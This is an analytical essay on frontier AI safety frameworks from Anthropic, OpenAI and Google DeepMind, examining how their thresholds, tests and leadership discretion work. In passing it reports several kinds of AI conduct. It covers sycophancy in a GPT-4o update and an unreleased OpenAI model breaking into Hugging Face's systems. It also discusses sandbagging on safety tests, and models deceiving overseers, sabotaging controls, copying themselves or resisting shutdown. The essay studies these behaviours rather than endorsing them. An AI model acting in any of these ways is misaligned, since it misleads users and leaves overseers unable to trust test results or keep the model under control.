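In May 2024 the UK and Republic of Korea governments took up the idea of thresholds in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models were to the thresholds. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

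The commitments end with a sentence that bears on residual judgment: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." They do not specify who should be able to make that assessment. A company could meet this standard with a threshold that only its own staff had enough information to apply, although the signatories also agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

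Companies could define thresholds by what a model can do or by an estimate of the risk. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of Anthropic's first policy with government guidance, tentatively favoured risk estimates. If a company set its ASL-4 threshold at a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, before safeguards, it would set its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. Although such thresholds look exact, the company would still have to use its judgment to estimate the risk.

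### Three days late and an unproven buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy, and the results are still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it thought better without changing the policy document, although on one reading it should have changed it.

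Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as *best-of-N* (letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer) and *chain-of-thought* prompting (asking it to reason step by step before it answers). A determined misuser would try both, so leaving them out can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had noted the gap in its internal report and thought the effect was probably small.

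In one unnamed domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. This was a bigger problem than a three-day delay, because testing at fourfold intervals is safe only if the buffer is larger than fourfold. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but accepted that it might need proper predictions later.

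Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk, since its models still tested well short of the thresholds. That conclusion may well have been right for the models of 2024, but it relied on the same tests whose gaps the review had just listed. Anthropic also concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of whether it was following them.

Only some of the lapses support the first lesson. The delay supports it somewhat, because Anthropic spent the extra days improving the tests, and a rigid deadline would have rewarded worse work. The buffer supports it strongly, since a company should not promise a number it cannot measure. The missing techniques count against it, because the policy already required Anthropic to use methods close to its best, and more freedom would not have made anyone remember to use them.

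The public would have learned less from the review without precise rules, since it could identify a test as three days late only because the test had a deadline. Precise promises also helped outsiders check Anthropic's conduct. In 2023 the company promised to publish a fuller list of its security measures after RAND, a research institute, released a report on protecting AI models. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new policy, points out that RAND published the report in late May 2024 and the list never appeared. Anthropic's account of its lapses omits this, although the company published a non-binding outline of planned measures alongside the new policy. Looser terms were harder to follow. One reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post from May 2024, could only guess how the company's "red line" and "yellow line" related to the sixfold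 buffer.

### Version 2.0 and the affirmative case

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. It required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, replacing the earlier promise to act when a model reached a particular score. If Anthropic could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards, even without proof of danger. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) traces the approach to safety cases, the structured arguments that organisations in high-risk industries write to show that a system is safe enough to run.

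Anthropic would first make a quick comparison between a model and the last one it had fully tested. It would then carry out a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could also order a full assessment at any time, a stop-only power.

The full assessment had four parts. First, staff had to map the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Second, they had to run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score did not come from a badly designed test. Third, they had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get enough useful help from a version without its safety training. Fourth, they had to make informal forecasts of how much the results might improve before the next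 full assessment.

The mapping requirement contained a catch-all clause that required Anthropic to make "a compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat model with a substantial amount of risk. If Anthropic failed, it could not find the model safe under its existing safeguards, which made this clause stronger than OpenAI's duty to search and report. But Anthropic attached the requirement to each capability threshold, so the clause seems to cover an unexpected route to a biological weapon better than a danger with no threshold of its own. Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion, acknowledging the potential risk in a footnote, because it did not think anyone understood the capability well enough. It put cyberattacks on a list for continuing study, with testing either before or after release.

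Staff would set out the case in a Capability Report and send it to the chief executive and the RSO, who would decide whether it was good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the LTBT first.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | A fourfold rise, or six months of other improvements |
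| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No figure; informal forecasts |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Techniques costing under 1 per cent of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage |
| What triggers stronger safeguards | A test score | Failure to make the affirmative case |
| How to clear a model in doubt | New tests and a policy change approved by the board | A decision by the chief executive and the RSO, who inform the board and the LTBT |

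Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also said that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that the science was too immature to set the size of a buffer. Anthropic went further in this direction in version 3 (2026), where it declines to specify in detail beforehand which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

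### How much trust version 2.0 asked for

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, was among the critics who objected that the new policy relied on the public trusting the company. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made the same objection, arguing that the old policy had at least been an attempt to draw red lines, whereas the new one depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter added that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release a model, because holding it back might endanger the company.

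Another reader replied that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either, and had not promised to design them before training began. This reader also argued that Amodei had gained only a veto, because he would see a report after the responsible team had concluded that the model was below the threshold. The critic accepted both points and withdrew those parts of the comment, but still thought that passing "at least 50% of the tasks" was a more objective trigger than an internal process that outsiders could not see.

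The reply is right about the old tests, apart from the placeholder tasks for autonomy. Its point about the veto is less convincing, because staff only make recommendations in the report. Amodei and Kaplan decide, and the policy's wording lets them use that power in either direction. A team that could not make the case would presumably tell them so, but nothing in the policy allows the team to block a release, and its members work for Amodei and Kaplan.

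Anthropic's two complaints about predefined tests also support different remedies. If tests may miss emerging risks, a company needs discretion to add precautions after a model has passed. It could keep the fixed tests as a minimum, so that a high score still triggered stronger safeguards, and require an affirmative case for models with low scores. Only the complaint that tests may be too conservative supports discretion to relax precautions, and version 1.0 already allowed that through a board vote and a visible change to the policy.

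That burden could have become too great if the company's best tests were changing every few months. Anthropic could still have published each new set of tests before running it, without a board vote. Outsiders could then have seen whether the company changed its tests after learning the scores.

The autonomy threshold shows how the new flexibility worked in practice. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this trigger into a checkpoint that called for more evaluation and faster preparation, but not for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that abilities at that level did not justify ASL-3. The commenter saw a weaker commitment and no adequate explanation. Both descriptions fit. Anthropic had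 learned something and had also reduced its own obligations, and outsiders could not see the evidence that had changed its mind.

Other changes loosened the policy in ways that Anthropic's complaints about testing do not explain. If another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic could now lower its own requirements, on the ground that it would be adding little to the danger. Version 1.0 had rejected this marginal-risk reasoning. Anthropic made the exception conditional on acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act, but did not list the change among the notable ones in its changelog. The reader who defended the policy found another gap. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures offering the same level of assurance, but the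 policy set no deadline for replacing them with the full safeguards.

Version 1.0 had never bound Anthropic completely, because the company could always revise the policy. An Anthropic employee makes this point in the 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, while granting that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". But outsiders can notice a broken or rewritten numerical promise much more easily than a weak argument accepted in a Capability Report, especially when the public receives only a summary.

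Anthropic did offer some outside checks. It would ask external experts for input on its assessments, and about once a year it would commission a third party to review whether it had followed its main procedures. That review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Amodei and Kaplan had received a report and informed the board of their decision, but the job would not include judging whether the report's argument was sound.

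## 2025: OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrite their clauses

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic's version 2.0 took effect. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaced the scorecard's four risk ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and gave specific criteria for deciding which dangers to watch. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework that September, adding a danger that OpenAI had removed in April.

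OpenAI was still applying version 2 in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* used version 2 to rate OpenAI's model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

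### Five criteria for a danger worth tracking

OpenAI reserves the framework for *severe harm*, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a *Tracked Category* if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
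3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model within the area would produce severe harm.
4. *Net new*: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Three categories qualified in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A model at the High threshold could significantly worsen an existing danger, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The halt is the framework's firmest rule, although OpenAI decides what counts as adequate.

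Measurability is the only one of the five criteria that concerns the state of OpenAI's tests rather than the danger itself. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the Tracked Categories as the areas where the company has mature evaluations.

There is a reasonable case for the requirement. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, a company that promises to act at that threshold has committed to very little, and outsiders could never show that it broke its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a risk still exists even if quantifying it requires more research. He would keep such a risk on the main list, assess it qualitatively for now, and treat a model as High whenever testers suspected it might be.

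Within its Tracked Categories, OpenAI has already treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. The measurability criterion limits this caution to dangers the company already knows how to test for. If its tests in a tracked area are poor, OpenAI can err on the side of safety, but if it has no tests for an area, it has no threshold to apply.

### What happened to persuasion

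OpenAI removed the 2023 scorecard's persuasion category from Version 2 and did not keep persuasion as a topic for further research. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle its own share through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

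Persuasion fits several of the criteria poorly. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but it is much harder to measure how many such conversations would lead to thousands of deaths. Propaganda also existed before 2021, so OpenAI would have to show that AI makes it possible on a new scale. Opinions usually change slowly enough for other people to respond.

Mowshowitz thought the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. He saw some sense in it, since a company has less need to prevent a harm that people can repair afterwards. But he objected that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to repair the harm, and that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its own testers that it was not especially persuasive.

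*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an online forum, disagreed and called the removal right. Its author was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus, so the two critics may have had different dangers in mind. Mowshowitz was thinking about an AI that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and a company could drop a test based on newspaper opinion pieces without having addressed that danger.

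Version 2 no longer has a category that covers the worry of the tester whom a model talked out of a firm opinion. The company could still investigate, and its policies on political use might limit what customers did with the model. But nothing in the framework would make the model's release depend on what he found.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. The framework lists harmful manipulation among its four systemic risks and sets a lower bar for harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks, and it sets no level of manipulation ability at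 which it would have to hold a model back.

### Research Categories and their "potential responses"

OpenAI placed five *Research Categories* between the Tracked Categories and the dangers it leaves out. They cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria for tracking. Some need better tests, while others would not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

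| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use | Find a way to draw out its true ability, or assume a cautious upper bound |
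| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Give meaningful help towards a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

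*Misalignment* here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Several of the responses would be serious precautions if OpenAI had promised them. For every Research Category, it promises only to keep developing threat models, work on better tests, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The SAG receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend a change.

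None of the five categories has a High or Critical threshold, so a reader cannot tell when a potential response would be due. The response to autonomous replication would only be to begin tracking it, when a model might already have the ability. OpenAI's promise to publish test results also covers only the Tracked Categories.

OpenAI justifies this by saying that its threat models in these areas are not mature enough for the scrutiny it gives the Tracked Categories. That is easier to accept for nuclear weapons, where much of the knowledge is classified, than for sandbagging. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, every score in every Tracked Category may be wrong. OpenAI still treats sandbagging as a matter for research and does not commit to a response.

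The boundary between research and obligation is also unclear in places. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But the entry on long-range autonomy suggests that such safeguards might also depend on autonomy, and according to the forum review, it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to require both. Mowshowitz objected more fundamentally to the entry on undermining safeguards. He thought that if a highly capable model is trying to defeat its controls, the company should reconsider releasing it at all rather than look for stronger controls.

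### Can a high score be set aside?

Under section 3.3 of the framework, staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the automated test results and any observations that affect how to read them. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a *deep dive*, OpenAI's name for slower work by human experts, laboratories or outside evaluators.

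It is unclear whether the SAG may clear a model that scored above an indicator. OpenAI says the SAG may find that a model has not crossed the threshold "if the scalable evaluations did not cross their indicative thresholds". On a strict reading, a high score rules out that finding. The sentence about holistic judgment fits this reading because it concerns the determination that a threshold "has been reached". The SAG could then use its judgment to find a model dangerous despite reassuring scores, but not to clear a model despite high ones.

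Other parts of the section count against the strict reading. OpenAI says the SAG's next steps "can include" the three options, which leaves room for others. An indicator shows only that a model *may* have reached a threshold. Deep dives check what the automated tests found, and checking a high score would have little point if it could never change the conclusion. OpenAI's example of evidence for holistic judgment is information about whether the tests are sound, which could discredit a high score as easily as a low one.

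OpenAI probably means that the SAG should not dismiss a high score immediately but may do so after a deep dive. Even this gives less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI calls a deep dive appropriate if the group "needs additional evidence", and the group decides whether it does. OpenAI removed most of the doubt in its 2026 governance framework, which explicitly allows holistic judgment in both directions by applying it to the determination that a threshold "has or has not been reached".

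The SAG's discretion to be more cautious is clearer. If every score is low, it "may" clear the model, so it could instead ask for a deep dive in response to the biologist's worry from the imagined case, though it is not required to.

OpenAI treats a round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The forum review agrees, but notes that ruling out a danger on the basis of a low score requires an upper bound. A company can estimate one by adding a safety buffer for what better methods might draw out. Suppose an indicator is set at 70 per cent, a model scores 60, and later techniques could plausibly add 15 points. With the buffer, the model counts as 75 and needs a closer look. OpenAI gives no such buffer in version 2. Its 2026 framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size, so if a buffer is added at all, the SAG has to set it by judgment.

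The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially extend the frontier (even if only staff use them), and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. In ambiguous cases, the SAG also makes the final decision on whether the framework applies. If it decides that an update falls outside the framework, the process ends before anyone has run the required tests.

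### When a rival releases something dangerous

A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The forum review found this wording nearly empty because it could fit any level of danger and does not specify how sure the company must be. OpenAI lists examples, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or limiting access to trusted users, but cautions against treating them as a definitive checklist. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose further safeguards, and tries to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

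Section 4.3 lets OpenAI require less if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

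The reasoning is about marginal risk, as in Anthropic's version 2.0. The power can only loosen safeguards, but its conditions are stricter than those on most of OpenAI's other discretionary powers, and outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it.

Mowshowitz liked the duty of public acknowledgement and wanted OpenAI to go further by naming the other company and describing what it had done. He also worried that two developers might each accuse the other of recklessness. That could easily happen, because safeguards can't all be measured on a single scale. One company may monitor its users closely but guard its model files poorly, while another does the opposite, and each can sincerely claim to be more careful. Mowshowitz proposed requiring that one company's precautions include all of the other's and more, with a trusted third party to confirm it. The forum review also welcomed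 the section but did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals.

A less noticeable passage, on how the SAG judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, may matter more. One of the four things the SAG considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other developers' safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the conditions of section 4.3 to that assessment. If a rival released a poorly protected model, OpenAI could announce that it was lowering its requirements, or the SAG could find that lighter safeguards were sufficient given what was already on the market. OpenAI has to tell the public that it is making an adjustment only in the first case, and it does not explain where that case ends and the second begins.

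### Who has the last word at OpenAI

Appendix B of version 2 leaves "all final decisions" to leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who can still act without the SAG. Those decisions include whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the members do not have to agree on a recommendation.

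OpenAI says the short terms are intended to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experience. They also mean that a member who has spent the year objecting to releases depends on the person whose releases they opposed for reappointment.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports. The board can still reverse a decision or order a different course of action, but version 2 drops the schedule of monthly reports. OpenAI also does not commit to waiting for the board before a release. The board can withdraw a model after release, but that helps less if someone has already misused it.

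Leadership also decides whether to amend the framework, after the SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation through the usual process. Mowshowitz concluded that leaders could alter any requirement that stood in their way. That would include the halt at the Critical threshold.

He would have preferred four separate vetoes, held by the team that runs the tests, the SAG, leadership and the board. If each veto independently stopped half of all dangerous releases and one in ten safe ones, the four together would stop about 94 per cent of dangerous releases and about 34 per cent of safe ones. But the reviewers would not be independent, because they would see much of the same evidence and leadership would have appointed some of them. Extra vetoes would therefore add less protection than this calculation suggests.

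The forum review advised readers to think of OpenAI as doing whatever its leadership wants, and said that objections from the SAG or the board would probably fail. This is more a prediction about people than a reading of the text, and events in 2026 count somewhat against its bleakest version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. But it took these steps after a serious breach and under heavy public scrutiny, so they are weaker evidence of how leadership would treat a quiet objection from the SAG.

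| Clause in version 2 | Who may use it | Direction | Record of reasons | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment on a threshold | The SAG, subject to leadership | Probably two-way | OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning | Read published results for major releases, possibly redacted |
| Lowering safeguards after a rival's release | OpenAI; no separate decision-maker named | Removes caution | Public acknowledgement, with supporting information | See that OpenAI has made the change, but not block it |
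| Final decision on release | The chief executive or a designee | Two-way | Published reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted | Read the reasoning, but not appeal |
| Reversing leadership | The board | Two-way | No specific requirement | No specific right to learn of it |

Unlike the public, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. Outside experts take part only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The forum review called this weaker but more honest than the 2023 framework, in which OpenAI promised independent audits of its scorecard. According to the review, OpenAI then ignored that promise.

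### The dispute over "unknown unknowns"

Version 2 has neither the scorecard row for "unknown unknowns" nor the standing duty to search for them. OpenAI still uses what it calls a holistic risk assessment to choose its categories, and it updates the list periodically or when it learns something significant.

Mowshowitz thought this gave up the most valuable feature of the old arrangement, which treated unidentified dangers as a threat already instead of waiting to revise the framework once a danger became known. "That's the whole point," he wrote of the older approach. He saw the same gap in the way OpenAI designs safeguards, where staff list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm and then address each one. That may work for models whose behaviour people can anticipate, but he argued that a system that knows more than its developers may cause harm in a way nobody listed.

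In a footnote, the forum reviewer welcomed the removal of the category because it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

The footnote makes two claims. The second is well supported, since the workstream left almost no public trace. But a company can neglect a sensible duty, so the neglect does not show that the idea was confused. The first claim has to rest on the category itself. A rating for unknown unknowns needs evidence, and it is difficult to say what evidence would move a model from Medium to High. Mowshowitz had rated GPT-4 Turbo Medium in that row, but another informed observer could have rated it Low, and no test would have settled the disagreement.

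Some parts of a catch-all clause do not need a rating. A company can assign people to search for new dangers and publish what they did. It can also take precautions that work whatever the danger is, such as releasing a model gradually, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it off. The objection that the category made no sense hardly applies to these measures, which would address much of Mowshowitz's concern.

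OpenAI's experience in 2026 only partly supports him. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated its abilities, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying "you should expect the unexpected". But the danger itself was known, because OpenAI had already warned in version 2 that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past its sandboxes and monitoring.

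A scorecard row for unnamed dangers would probably not have corrected that mistake, but broader monitoring might have. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its model Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". General precautions like these take a lot of computing power because they apply to every model, including the many that would never have caused trouble.

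### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's framework has had four editions, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April 2026 edition, version 3.1, was still the latest on 23 September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows that version's scheme of levels.

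The framework centres on *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3, which added a critical level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 added *Tracked Capability Levels* for less extreme harm in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation.

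Within five months, OpenAI had removed persuasion and Google DeepMind had added manipulation, though both were working with the same immature science. Google DeepMind labels its level exploratory, which suggests that a company can keep a poorly understood danger on its main list without claiming to measure it well. One tester who changed his mind would fall far short of the level, but his notes would be relevant to a question the company had committed to assess.

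In its catch-all clause, Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether serious risks may arise in other areas and to update its approach "as appropriate". The clause sets no deadline and does not specify what happens to a model in the meantime. The section on accepting risk is more definite, because a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies this by stating that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the dangerous scenarios.

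That inference is sound for the scenarios on the list, but for any other severe danger it makes the narrowing of responsibility a matter of policy. Google has further safety practices outside the framework that cover other risks, and its staff consider expert opinion and outside evaluations as well as test scores when they assess a model. But they use all of that evidence to decide whether the model has reached a listed level. OpenAI's wording is slightly more open, since the SAG "may" clear a model with low scores and is free to keep investigating.

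Google DeepMind also allows itself to move its *alert thresholds*. Each is set below a critical level to warn that a model may soon reach that level. The company may adjust a threshold if rapid progress makes the gap too small. It may also update one as part of its response to an alert, if staff judge that the model's risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level.

Suppose the alert is set at 60 points, a model scores 62, and staff believe that real danger begins at about 90. Moving the alert to 75 would avoid a false alarm with every later model, but if danger actually begins at 76, the new alert would give almost no warning. Anthropic's first policy allowed a similar change but required that it be published and put to a board vote, neither of which the passage on alert thresholds requires.

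Google DeepMind's framework sets fewer conditions on considering rivals' conduct than OpenAI's section 4.3 does. When judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This comparison is part of the ordinary assessment, and the passage does not require Google DeepMind to announce it or to keep stronger protections than the less careful company.

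The rules on guarding a model's files have a similar structure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the new edition raised the recommended standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But the company may accept a different level of security that it considers adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the files outweigh the risks. The commitment is therefore less firm than the recommended standard alone might suggest.

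Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that precautions should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The admission is useful to readers, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular decision broke the framework.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Companies have borrowed clauses from one another. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired its five criteria, and Mowshowitz traces the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta, which he had already criticised for it. Borrowing also spreads good ideas, such as the Capabilities Reports that OpenAI modelled partly on Anthropic's. But if several developers adopt the same test for which dangers count, all of them could fail to track a slow-moving danger, and comparing their frameworks would not reveal the gap. Google DeepMind's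 decision on manipulation is valuable partly because it departed from this pattern.

Microsoft's qualitative thresholds and the numerical benchmarks that METR noted at xAI require judgment at different times. Someone has to interpret a qualitative threshold after the results are in, when a release may be waiting. With a benchmark, people exercise much of the judgment earlier, when they choose the questions and the passing score. An advantage of benchmarks is that outsiders can check whether a model stayed within the published number, though they cannot tell from the score whether that number has much to do with danger.

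## 2025 to early 2026: decisions when the tests did not settle the matter

Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several decisions in which test scores left room for doubt or experienced testers had concerns that the scores did not reflect. Most of the evidence comes from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The earliest case fell outside OpenAI's safety framework, but it is the closest to the hypothetical case of a model that passes its tests and still worries the people who tried it.

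### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update had done well on automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some in-house experts who had spent time with the model thought it felt slightly off. None had identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

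OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User approval, which had persuaded OpenAI to launch the update, had probably helped to cause the fault too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

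OpenAI did not use the Preparedness Framework to make this decision. It checks potential frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it reviewed personality and general behaviour through a separate process that it admitted was less formal. The episode is therefore not evidence of how the company uses the framework's clause on "holistic judgment".

It does show that experienced testers can notice something that every available measurement misses. It is harder to tell from one case how much weight such hunches deserve. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out well, blocking the launch each time would mostly delay good updates, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens.

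OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, relying on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. Under this promise, such signals can block a launch but cannot justify one. The promise is firmer than the framework, which allows the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to respond to testers' worries but does not require it to. OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, or who decides.

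### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having found that the model needed them. The relevant threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would mean significant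 additional risk. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out the ability; above 0.80 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
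| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

These results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task, landed between the lines on the other and fell well short on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of those questions unreliable. In the planning trial it scored 63 per cent, on the acceptable side of the 2.8 line, which corresponds to 70 per cent. But Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side, so the trial could not show which side of the line the model was on. No model could have reached the upper line of 5 times, because the comparison group scored 25 per cent and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement.

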